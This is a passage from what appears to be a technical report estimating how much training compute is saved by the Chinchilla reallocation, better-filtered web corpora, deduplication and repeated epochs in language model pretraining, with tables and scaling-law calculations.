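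The table repeats the calculation with each set of constants. Gundlach and colleagues report the 3.7 multiplier, and the others were calculated for this report from the published formulas.

| Division of compute | Tokens per parameter | Hoffmann's constants, rounded | Hoffmann's constants, unrounded | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
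| Kaplan's rule at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.2 | 11 | 8.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| MT-NLG | 0.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The re-estimated constants are the most credible because they imply an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, in line with Hoffmann's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. Hoffmann's published constants imply about 70. With the re-estimated constants, GPT-3's multiplier is 1.6, about half what it is with the published ones.

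Considerable uncertainty remains. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on parameters in their third method. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate 0.51, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the data from the published chart and found a central value of about 0.50, with an interval of similar width. Both later estimates support growing parameters and tokens about equally, but neither gives a precise multiplier at a given scale.

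The true multipliers could be somewhat higher for two more reasons. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter because the losses were much higher than the formula predicts. Kaplan's rule gives a ratio in that range at GPT-3's budget, so the formula may underestimate the loss there. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at large budgets than their power law predicts, in which case GPT-3 and Gopher were even more oversized.

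### The case for calling it algorithmic

A developer could adopt the new split without better chips, a new architecture or a new source of text, so the reallocation is algorithmic under the broad definition that Gundlach and colleagues use.

Chinchilla supports this view, because most of the text it needed was already in DeepMind's collection, MassiveText. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens included only about a fifth of the collection's news articles and three quarters of its books. Some text was repeated, with 1.24 passes through the main set of web pages and 3.4 through Wikipedia. But DeepMind didn't need a better corpus, and the average token was about as good as before. DeepMind now knew that training on the unused text would help more than making the model larger.

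The new split also worked for other corpora. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on C4 and on computer code from GitHub, the exponents for parameters were 0.50 and 0.53. The best number of tokens per parameter may still depend on the corpus. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which the best number was lower for better data. A developer who improves the corpus may therefore have to change the split as well, and part of the resulting gain would be due to the two changes together.

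### The case for calling it data

According to the re-estimated constants, the model that matches GPT-3's loss with the least compute has 41 billion parameters and trains on 777 billion tokens, 2.6 times as many as GPT-3 used. If that much text isn't available, the developer can't get the full compute saving. The next table shows the training run that matches GPT-3 with the least compute when text is limited and each token is used only once.

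| Tokens available | Parameters needed | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 175 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.0 |
| 400 billion | 98 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.3 |
| 500 billion | 69 billion | 2.1 × 10^23 | 1.5 |
| 777 billion or more | 41 billion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 |

The saving requires both extra text and knowledge of the right formula. A developer who knows the formula but has no extra text saves nothing, and a developer who believes Kaplan's rule would not train on the extra text even if it were available. The first 200 billion additional tokens provide most of the saving, because the loss changes little near the best split.

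Although the reallocation depends on having more text, it isn't a data improvement in the same sense as a better filter. A better filter makes each token more useful, whereas the reallocation uses more tokens of the same kind, and the compute figure already includes processing them. The supply of text is better treated as a condition that determines how much compute a developer can save by reallocating.

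That condition becomes harder to meet as compute budgets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and that one with 10 trillion parameters needs over 200 trillion. If fresh text runs out first, developers have to reuse it or accept a less efficient split of compute between parameters and tokens.

### The case for calling it neither

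The reallocation could also count as the correction of a mistake. The size of the gain then depends on how far earlier models were from the best split, not on how good the new rule is. The same rule would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.6 for GPT-3, 2.0 for Gopher and 2.9 for MT-NLG. A developer who had already found the best split by trial and error would have gained nothing.

This objection is only partly convincing, since every improvement in methods replaces something worse, and a badly chosen learning rate is also a mistake. But the reallocation differs from a new optimizer, which can beat the old one even when researchers tune both as well as they can. Tuning the old recipe would already include finding the best split of compute, so a new split couldn't improve on it. In Davidson and colleagues' procedure for measuring multipliers, all models should divide their compute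 well, so the reallocation would have a multiplier of 1 by design.

The reallocation's contribution to a historical estimate also depends on the starting date. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than their rule recommended, because of hardware constraints. If those earlier models were closer to the best split than GPT-3 and Gopher, an estimate that starts in 2020 includes only the recovery from a setback, while one that starts earlier also includes the setback. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many past models nobody knows which rule the developers followed, so a multiplier based on Kaplan's rule does not measure what the change actually saved.

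The correction also can't be repeated, because a developer who already trains with the best split has nothing left to gain from this source. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months. At that rate, a factor of 1.6 equals between five and six months of progress, and a factor of 11 equals more than two years. A forecaster who extrapolates past rates should first remove the reallocation, and the amount to remove depends heavily on whether the baseline is Kaplan's rule or GPT-3's actual split.

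On balance, the reallocation is best counted as a one-time gain in methods that depends on the supply of text, and reported separately from other methods. Its measured size also depends on the statistical approach. Even with separate data on parameters and tokens, an estimate can attribute the gain to scaling only if its formula correctly describes the trade-off between them. Ho and colleagues considered whether new scaling laws had changed the exponents themselves, and tested three versions of their model that allowed for different kinds of exponents. These versions predicted held-out results almost as well as the one they chose, so the historical data could not clearly show whether the exponents had changed.

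The choice of figure affects how much past progress remains to be explained. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of a 3,360-fold total gain by 2023, the factor of 3.7 accounts for about 16% on a logarithmic scale. Using the 2.4 from the re-estimated constants instead would lower that share to about 11%.

### Training past the optimum

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A different ratio is often better for a developer who plans to use the model, because running it takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. A developer who expects heavy use can train a smaller model on far more tokens, which takes more compute in training but less each time the model runs.

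The re-estimated formula shows how much extra training this takes. The first model in the table is Chinchilla, and the other two are hypothetical models with the same predicted loss. The last column shows how many tokens a model must process in use before the savings offset the additional training compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens in use to break even |
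|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | — |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 2.5 trillion |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 811 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 14 trillion |

Halving the model's size takes only 30% more training compute, which a popular service could quickly recover by running the smaller model. Shrinking it to 20 billion parameters takes 3.3 times as much training compute and more than eleven times as much text. The last row is a rough guide at best, because the formula comes from runs that used at most 500 billion tokens and may not hold for 16 trillion.

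In a record of training compute, this choice looks like a loss of efficiency. The 20-billion-parameter model needs 3.3 times as much compute as Chinchilla for the same performance, even though its developer's training methods are no worse. If better methods and data had meanwhile cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3, the record would show no progress. An estimate that compares the undertrained models of 2020 and 2021 with later models trained past the optimum can therefore understate software progress, while one that ends with compute-optimal models like Chinchilla includes the full benefit of the Chinchilla reallocation.

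If analysts know a model's parameter and token counts, they can adjust for a split between the two that wasn't the best use of compute. They can use the formula to calculate how much compute a model with the best split would have needed to reach the same loss, then compare models by that amount. If they know only the total compute, they can't tell whether a developer used more because its training recipe was worse or because it chose a smaller model that would be cheaper to run.

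## How much compute does a better-filtered corpus save?

In controlled experiments, a good general-purpose filter for web pages cuts the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of roughly 2 to 3, compared with training on the same pages after only basic cleaning. The saving is larger when the baseline is a carelessly made corpus, and it varies several-fold between benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes from training runs of up to about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

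### From a web crawl to a corpus

Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) took everything in the archive from before 2023, a total of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. Their finished corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original total. They trained models on differently prepared versions of the text to find out which preparation steps helped.

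The first step is text extraction. Common Crawl stores pages as HTML, and a program has to separate the article from menus, adverts and formatting code. Common Crawl also supplies its own extracted text, which C4 and several other older corpora use. Replacing that text with the output of either of two other extraction programs raised the average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Some of the weakness of older corpora may therefore come from leftover menus, adverts and code rather than from a poor choice of pages.

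Next, language filters and simple rules discard spam, pages in unwanted languages, and pages that are very short or repeat the same line many times. This stage usually also includes deduplication, which removes extra copies of a text. These steps alone can produce a good corpus. RefinedWeb, a 2023 corpus made this way from Common Crawl alone, did better in the tests by Li and colleagues than C4, RedPajama and Dolma, although RedPajama and Dolma also contain selected sources such as Wikipedia.

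Much of what survives the rules is readable but teaches a model little, so developers use a classifier to score every page and keep only the best, often the top tenth. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline is a simple program that scores pages using their words and pairs of adjacent words. Its examples of good text are explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and a collection of instructions with answers, and its examples of bad text are ordinary web pages. A 7-billion-parameter model scored between 35% and 44% on the exam questions in MMLU, depending on which classifier filtered its training data. Human judgments of quality were of limited use for finding good training text.

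In 2024, Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rated as educational. The newest corpus in *pretraining progress is mostly data* is Ultra-FineWeb, from 2025. As an example of how filtering has advanced, the paper gives classifiers that predict which text will improve a model's measured performance.

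In the last step, mixing, developers add sources from outside the crawl, such as computer code or encyclopaedia articles, and decide how often each source appears in training. Increasing one source's share reduces the share left for the others, although mixing removes nothing outright.

### Reading a multiplier off two curves

To measure what a new corpus saves, researchers vary the data and keep everything else the same:

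1. Fix the model recipe, including the architecture, optimizer and tokenizer.
2. Train models on the old corpus at several compute budgets, and do the same with the new one.
3. Test all the models on the same benchmarks and plot the score against compute for each corpus.
4. Choose a score on the old corpus's curve and find the smallest budget at which the new corpus reaches it. The old budget divided by the new one is the compute multiplier.

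The multiplier corresponds to the horizontal distance between the curves. The vertical distance, in points, is a poor substitute because gaining another point may take little extra compute low on the curve and a lot near the top.

Li and colleagues provide fixed recipes at five budgets between 2 × 10^19 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and a suite of 53 tasks. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, trained 53 models on each corpus, with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Multiple-choice scores are hard to use at the lower end of this range because small models do little better than guessing. On MMLU, models trained on most of the corpora beat guessing only once they had about 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore fitted a scaling law to how well the models predict each benchmark's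 text, then converted those predictive scores into accuracy. This makes results from small models useful before their accuracy starts to rise.

Researchers can't rank corpora by each model's loss on held-out text from its own corpus, because predictable text gives a low loss whether or not it teaches the model anything. A filter that kept only repetitive product listings would do very well. Even ordinary web corpora differ in how predictable they are. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of two of them in which estimates of E, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, ranged from 1.68 to 2.01. Some of that 0.33 difference may come from the fitting, but with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, lowering the loss by that much from a starting point of 10^20 FLOP takes nearly 30 times the compute. A researcher who compared corpora by their own losses could therefore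 mistake easier text for a 30-fold gain.

Loss on a corpus's own text is still useful for choices within that corpus. For example, *pretraining progress is mostly data* uses it to find the best model size for each corpus and compute budget.

### Where better data enters the scaling law

A better corpus may or may not save the same factor of compute at every budget, depending on which part of the scaling law it changes. In the simplest case, each token in the new corpus is worth two in the old one. This changes the constant in the token penalty, and a developer who also adjusts the model's size saves a factor of 2 in compute at any budget. The new corpus could instead change the exponent, so that loss falls faster as compute grows.

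A better corpus could also lower the floor, the lowest loss a model can reach on a fixed test text. The floor depends partly on what the corpus leaves out. A model trained only on newspapers will never predict computer code well, however long it trains. Its floor on code is therefore above the level set by the code's own unpredictability, and a broader corpus would lower it.

The table shows three hypothetical corpora that each save a factor of 2 in compute at 10^20 FLOP, again using the re-estimated constants. Each budget is the compute used to train the model on the new corpus.

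| What the new corpus changes | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOP | At 10^22 FLOP | At 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: each token is worth two of the old | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent: 10% larger for loss against compute | 2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Floor: 0.085 lower | 2 | 5.6 | 170 |

In the last row, once training on the new corpus exceeds about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, no amount of training on the old corpus would match it. An experiment at 10^20 FLOP couldn't distinguish the three cases. A clean but narrow corpus might have the opposite effect, helping small models but leaving large ones with a higher loss floor.

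In theory, data strongly affects the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite several papers that support this, including a 2022 study by Sorscher and colleagues in which choosing the right training examples made error fall faster than any power law. Gundlach and colleagues add that, in practice, most corpora differ only moderately on benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues use a single multiplier for each comparison across the range from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, and a single multiplier fits a change in the constant better than a change in the floor.

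### The two readings of DataComp-LM

Estimates of the compute saved by better data are often based on *DataComp-LM*, but researchers take two different numbers from it. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the study claims a tenfold gain in efficiency for DCLM-Baseline, while most older web corpora are within a factor of 3 of one another at budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

The two numbers are compatible if their baselines differ. Suppose the factor of 10 is DCLM-Baseline's advantage over the weakest of the older corpora. If the strongest of them is three times as efficient as the weakest, DCLM-Baseline's advantage over the strongest is about 3.3.

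Experiments by Mizrahi and colleagues provide a check on that figure. They built a new filter, which selects pages that resemble benchmark questions, and compared it with DCLM-Baseline's filter and with no filter. Their filter cut the compute needed by a factor of 4.7 relative to the unfiltered pages and 1.8 relative to DCLM-Baseline. Dividing 4.7 by 1.8 gives a saving of about 2.6 from DCLM-Baseline's filter alone. The "unfiltered" pages had already gone through RefinedWeb's extraction and rules, so 2.6 is roughly the advantage over the best of the older corpora that Li and colleagues tested. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, that saving equals about eleven months of progress.

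The right number for a historical estimate depends on the period it covers. DCLM-Baseline appeared in 2024, so an estimate that ends in 2023, like that of Gundlach and colleagues, shouldn't include its full advantage. That supports their choice of a factor of at most 3 for data. Their reconstruction of past progress falls short of Ho and colleagues' total by a factor of 6.5, and a factor of 3 would close a little over half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. However, DCLM-Baseline is a public corpus, and companies may have had comparable filters earlier. Li and colleagues note that even developers who publish their models' parameters say little about the training text.

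*DataComp-LM* also compares its models with well-known ones, but these comparisons are weaker evidence. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but took 6.6 times as much compute to train. The two models differ in more than their data, so that ratio is not a data multiplier.

One difference between the models is how long they were trained. The compute ratio implies that Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,850 per parameter, compared with 380 for the DCLM model. Training that far past the optimum makes a run look inefficient. Adjusting for this with the re-estimated scaling law reduces Llama 3 8B's compute to about 2.5 times the DCLM model's. So Meta's decision to train a small model for a long time accounts for roughly half of the original ratio on a logarithmic scale.

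The comparison with the older Llama 2 7B is more robust. Li and colleagues' model, trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, scored 5 points higher on MMLU with a seventh of the compute. The same adjustment reduces the factor of 7 to about 4. Both adjusted figures are rough, and they still include the effects of differences in architecture and tokenizer.

### Newer corpora and filters

Nemotron-CC, released in late 2024, also starts from Common Crawl, but 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. A language model produced these by rephrasing web pages, mostly high-quality ones. Mizrahi and colleagues used the corpus as a second pool of pages for testing filters. The table gives the multipliers they report for their own filter and the savings these multipliers imply for the general-purpose filters.

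| Filter | Pool of pages | Multiplier over the unfiltered pool |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline's filter | Common Crawl with RefinedWeb's rules | 2.6 (implied) |
| DCLM-Baseline's filter | Nemotron-CC | 1.9 (implied) |
| Nemotron-CC's own high-quality selection | Nemotron-CC | 1.7 (implied) |
| Filter that targets the test benchmarks | Either pool | 4.7 |

The general-purpose filter saved less compute on Nemotron-CC than on the other pool, probably because Nemotron-CC was already better. Mizrahi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on ten benchmarks. Models trained on unfiltered Nemotron-CC averaged 64.9, while those trained on the other pool averaged 63.3 without a filter and 64.8 with DCLM-Baseline's filter. A developer who multiplied the published gains of a new pool and a new filter would therefore overestimate their combined effect.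 Contamination may also have raised Nemotron-CC's score. Mizrahi and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with test questions from the other pool, but the usual method, which looks for matching strings of words, can't find such passages after a model has rephrased them.

The filter in the last row saves more compute because it selects pages that resemble the kinds of questions in the test. A 2026 study, *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph*, takes a similar approach but measures resemblance by which neurons a text relies on in an existing language model. The method runs each page through the model and records the top 0.3% of neurons by their contribution to each layer's output. It does the same for example questions from a benchmark, then selects the pages whose sets of neurons are most similar to those of the questions.

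The experiments used 1.2-billion-parameter models, each trained on 30 billion tokens selected from a pool of 150 billion tokens of RefinedWeb. Averaged over six benchmarks, the new method cut compute by a factor of between 1.27 and 2.42 compared with the alternatives, which were random selection, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the filter by Mizrahi and colleagues. Judging by the average scores, 2.42 is probably the saving over random selection and 1.27 the saving over the best alternative. If so, the best alternative saved a factor of about 1.9 over random selection. These averages don't measure the gain for one general model, because in the main experiments each benchmark had its own selection of pages and its own model.

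The multipliers also leave out the compute that the filter uses. Running a 1.7-billion-parameter model over 150 billion tokens takes about 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP, more than twice the 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP needed to train one of the small models. With a multiplier of 2.42, a developer who trained only one such model would use more compute overall than with random selection. But the same neuron records can be reused for any number of benchmarks, and if six models share them, the multiplier is about 1.7 with the filter's compute included.

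### The same filter on different benchmarks

Mizrahi and colleagues calculated separate multipliers for the ten benchmarks in their average, using their own filter on Nemotron-CC. Five of them show the spread:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Multiplier over no filter |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 10.4 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 9.5 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 5.2 |
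| WebQuestions | Short factual questions | 2.8 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.8 |

The corpora, models and budgets are the same in every row, but the estimated reduction in compute from using the better corpus is 90% when measured with ARC-Easy and less than 50% with Winogrande.

Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that filtering helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents, as science facts are, and least when a model can learn the skill from almost any text. This fits the results for ARC-Easy and Winogrande, but WebQuestions also tests factual knowledge and has one of the smaller multipliers. The explanation is plausible but not good enough to predict the multiplier for a new benchmark.

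The gain from a general-purpose filter also depends on the benchmark. In the runs with 1.4 trillion tokens, DCLM-Baseline's filter raised the MMLU score from 54.6% to 63.1%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, the score barely changed, from 60.5% to 60.4%, and on WebQuestions it fell from 25.6% to 24.4%.

The benefit of another filter also varied by test. In the neuron-activation study, when the FineWeb-Edu classifier was used to choose educational pages, scores were 5.8 points higher than with random selection on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, but 1.2 points lower on XStoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a story. The filter didn't help on XStoryCloze, though the drop may be noise, since repeated runs with random selection varied by about half a point and averaged slightly less than the random-selection run in the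 comparison.

There doesn't seem to be a single set of good web pages that all filters converge on. Mizrahi and colleagues compared DCLM-Baseline with a corpus selected by a version of their own filter that used 39 benchmarks outside the final test. The two corpora shared only 32% of their documents, yet the models trained on them had nearly identical average scores.

### Does the saving last at larger scale?

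Comparing many corpora is practical only with small models, so it matters whether small experiments pick the right corpus. Li and colleagues tested ten ways of preparing data at several scales and compared the results with those of 7-billion-parameter models. The correlation was 0.84 for models with 412 million parameters, 0.96 at 1.4 billion and 0.98 at 2.8 billion. DataDecide, a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, compared experiments at one small scale with extrapolations from several, and according to Mizrahi and colleagues it recommends the single scale.

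Small runs can therefore separate good corpora from bad ones. They are less reliable for corpora of similar quality, because with a correlation of 0.84 the order of closely ranked corpora can still change. A correct ranking also does not show how large the gain is. One corpus could stay ahead of another at every scale while its multiplier shrank from 3 to 1.1.

There is some evidence of such shrinking for strict filters. Mizrahi and colleagues varied how much of Nemotron-CC their filter kept. Below 10^21 FLOP, the best models trained on the top 3% of the tokens. Around 10^22 FLOP the best share was 10%, and beyond 10^23 FLOP, where they relied on extrapolation, it was 30%. They fitted the formula

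F = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25,

where F is the best percentage to keep and C is training compute. If the formula held at larger budgets, F would reach 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and this kind of filter would then have no advantage left. That is a long way outside the data, and Mizrahi and colleagues warn that a different curve may fit better near 100%. The best share also rises much more slowly when a developer keeps the model's size fixed and trains it for longer, as many do.

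A likely reason for the trend is that large models can learn something from mediocre pages and benefit from their variety. *pretraining progress is mostly data* also argues this, suggesting that small models have little capacity to store such pages, whereas large ones have room for them. Its experiments stop at 10^19 FLOP, however, so they can't test the idea.

Results for individual model sizes are mixed. With the filter based on 39 other benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model beat one trained on unfiltered text by 4.9 points after 140 billion tokens, but by only 1.7 points after 1.4 trillion. In the neuron-activation study, the gain on HellaSwag was 9.0 points for a 1.2-billion-parameter model and still 8.4 points for one with 7 billion parameters. Neither comparison gives a multiplier directly, because the compute needed to gain a point changes along the curve. With the trend in the best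 share, they suggest that a multiplier measured at 10^21 FLOP is more likely to be too high than too low for the same filter at 10^25.

The limited supply of text makes this more likely. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the pool of pages at each scale contains 57 times as many tokens as the model trains on, so a filter can discard 98% of the pool without running short. A developer who needs 15 trillion tokens from the full pool of 240 trillion can discard at most 94%, even before removing duplicates. Mizrahi and colleagues likewise assume unlimited data in their scaling curves, but the top tenth of Nemotron-CC contains only about 630 billion tokens. To train for 15 trillion tokens on that tenth alone, a developer would have to use it about 24 times.

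## How should duplicated and repeated data be counted?

Training on the top tenth of Nemotron-CC for 24 passes takes as much compute as training on 15 trillion fresh tokens, because the model processes every token again on each pass, but the model learns less. By a formula explained below, those 24 passes are equivalent to about 8 trillion fresh tokens. A run that repeats its data therefore has one token count for compute and a smaller one for how much the data improves the model, and confusing the two leads to a wrong estimate of progress.

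Some repetition is accidental, because the web contains many copies of the same text. Developers also repeat data on purpose. When they have enough compute to train on more text than they have, they go through the whole corpus several times, and each pass is called an epoch. A few extra epochs do almost no harm, but a small amount of heavily duplicated text can do a lot of harm.

### Accidental duplicates

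*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) searched four corpora with two programs. One finds every string of 50 or more tokens that occurs more than once and removes the extra copies. The other looks for nearly identical documents, such as flight adverts that differ only in the city names.

| Corpus | Documents with a near copy | Tokens in repeated strings |
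|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark (single sentences from news) | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.4% | 2.8% |

The makers of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates. C4 still contained one 61-word passage about wedding ideas 61,036 times.

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. The models had similar perplexity on C4 test documents that had no copy in the training data. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated strings lowered perplexity by almost 3 points, whereas repeated runs of a smaller model varied by about 1 point. The clearest change was in memorisation. When the model trained on the original corpus generated text without a prompt, 1.9% of its output was copied from its training data in strings of 50 tokens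 or more. Deduplication cut this to between 0.1% and 0.2%.

Deduplication reduced compute only slightly. If a model reaches the same perplexity after one pass through a deduplicated corpus with 7.2% fewer tokens, the compute multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.072), or 1.08. If the same held on RealNews, the multiplier would be 1.24. By comparison, a good filter for data quality reduces compute by a factor of 2 to 3.

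The choice of test text can hide even this saving. In C4, 4.6% of the validation documents had a near copy in the training set. The models trained on deduplicated text had higher perplexity on those documents because they could not memorise them.

### When duplicates do harm

Counting duplicates as merely wasted tokens can badly understate how much they harm a model. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens appeared once and the other 10% were copies of a small sample, such as 1% of the total repeated 10 times or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

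A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, performing about as well as one with 400 million parameters. A model half the size takes half the compute to train on the same number of tokens, so the repetition wasted about half of the compute.

The copies did more harm than wasting a tenth of the model's data. The re-estimated Chinchilla constants predict that an 800-million-parameter model needs only about 31 billion fresh tokens to match a 400-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion. The model trained with the copies had 90 billion fresh tokens, so by this estimate the 10 billion copied tokens cancelled the benefit of roughly 60 billion fresh ones.

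Repeating text only a few times did little damage, as did repeating a tiny sample very many times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage is greatest when the model can memorise the repeated text but must use much of its capacity to do so. In support of this, the damage peaked where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero.

Larger models reached this point after fewer copies. An extrapolation to models with hundreds of billions of parameters predicts noticeable damage from text that appears only twice. Hernandez and colleagues expect the real effect to be milder, because developers train such models on more than 100 billion tokens.

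The damage from repeated data also depends on the test. When copies made up 3% of the training tokens, overall loss rose to that of a model up to 15% smaller. On a test of copying, where the model continued a repeated paragraph from *Harry Potter*, loss rose to that of a model up to three times smaller. A deduplicated corpus can therefore have different multipliers on different tests, just as a filtered one can.

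### How much later deduplication helped

Stricter deduplication may add little to a corpus whose obvious copies are already gone. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) removed every C4 document that shared a string of 100 characters with another, which cut the corpus from 178 billion tokens to 21 billion. They trained a model with 4.2 billion parameters on the remaining text for four epochs, but deduplication did not improve its results on 19 language tasks. Results did improve when they kept only the quarter of documents with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. Filtering worked better on a noisier corpus, and they recommend reserving it for such data.

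In the two studies of C4, the amount of text removed also depended heavily on the definition of a duplicate. Lee and colleagues removed 7% of the tokens by cutting repeated strings, while Muennighoff and colleagues removed 88% by discarding whole documents. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) notes that different definitions can be equally valid and that no method finds every copy in hundreds of gigabytes of text. The number of unique tokens in a corpus is therefore uncertain even when its makers publish a figure.

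### What a repeated pass is worth

To measure the value of deliberate repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and on up to 900 billion tokens. They summarise the results with a formula for effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would have given the same result. The derivation has three steps:

1. The first pass through U unique tokens is worth U.
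2. Each further pass is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. After R repetitions the total is U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R U.
3. Define R* as (1 − δ)/δ. If δ is small, the sum is close to

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

D′ then replaces D in the scaling law. The best fit was R* = 15.4, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the one before. The table applies the formula to a corpus of 100 billion unique tokens.

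| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective data | Average value of a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 93% |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 66% |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 38% |
| 100 | 10 trillion | 1.64 trillion | 16% |

However long the developer trains, 100 billion tokens never count for more than 1.64 trillion.

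One comparison directly tests the formula's claim about four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Scores on language tasks also did not differ significantly up to about four passes.

Repetition also changes the best way to divide compute between model size and training length. In the fitted formula, extra parameters lose their value faster than extra epochs do, so a developer with little text should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with 27% fewer parameters than the rule recommends reached a lower loss than one that followed the rule.

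### How reliable is the formula?

The formula is much less certain for 40 passes than for four. Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted the exact sum from step 2, which matched their runs slightly better and gave δ = 0.0104. Under this fit, 100 billion tokens count as 394 billion when seen four times and as 3.3 trillion when seen 40 times. The four-pass figure is close to the simpler formula's result, but the 40-pass figure is more than double.

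The formula also assumes that another pass never makes a model worse. In practice, too many passes cause overfitting, and the model's loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs and excluded the ones they could identify from the fit. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that loss eventually rose when they trained a 300-million-parameter model repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens.

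Later work suggests that R* may not be constant. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with between 14 million and 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens. In their results, R* falls as models grow and as the number of fresh tokens per parameter rises. Holding R* constant made prediction errors about 40% larger. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fit gives an R* of about 8 for a model with 100 million parameters and 4 for one with 600 million.

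When extrapolated to larger models, this fit gives repeated data much less value than the earlier fit does. For a model with 5 billion parameters, it would count 100 billion tokens seen four times as about 240 billion tokens, instead of 373 billion. It would count forty passes as about 270 billion, less than a fifth of the earlier fit's figure for the same number of passes.

The 8.7-billion-parameter run provides a rough check on both formulas. If the whole 0.5% difference in loss came from the data, four passes through 44 billion tokens had the same effect as about 150 billion fresh tokens. The constant R* predicts 164 billion, and the fit by Qin and colleagues predicts about 120 billion. One run isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the extrapolated fit is too pessimistic at this size. Either formula gives a usable estimate for four passes, but effective data is uncertain by a factor of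 several for forty passes through a large corpus.

R* may also depend on the kind of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the same formula to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to reconstruct corrupted text. A method that gets more out of each repetition increases effective data without changing the corpus.

### Strict filters and repetition

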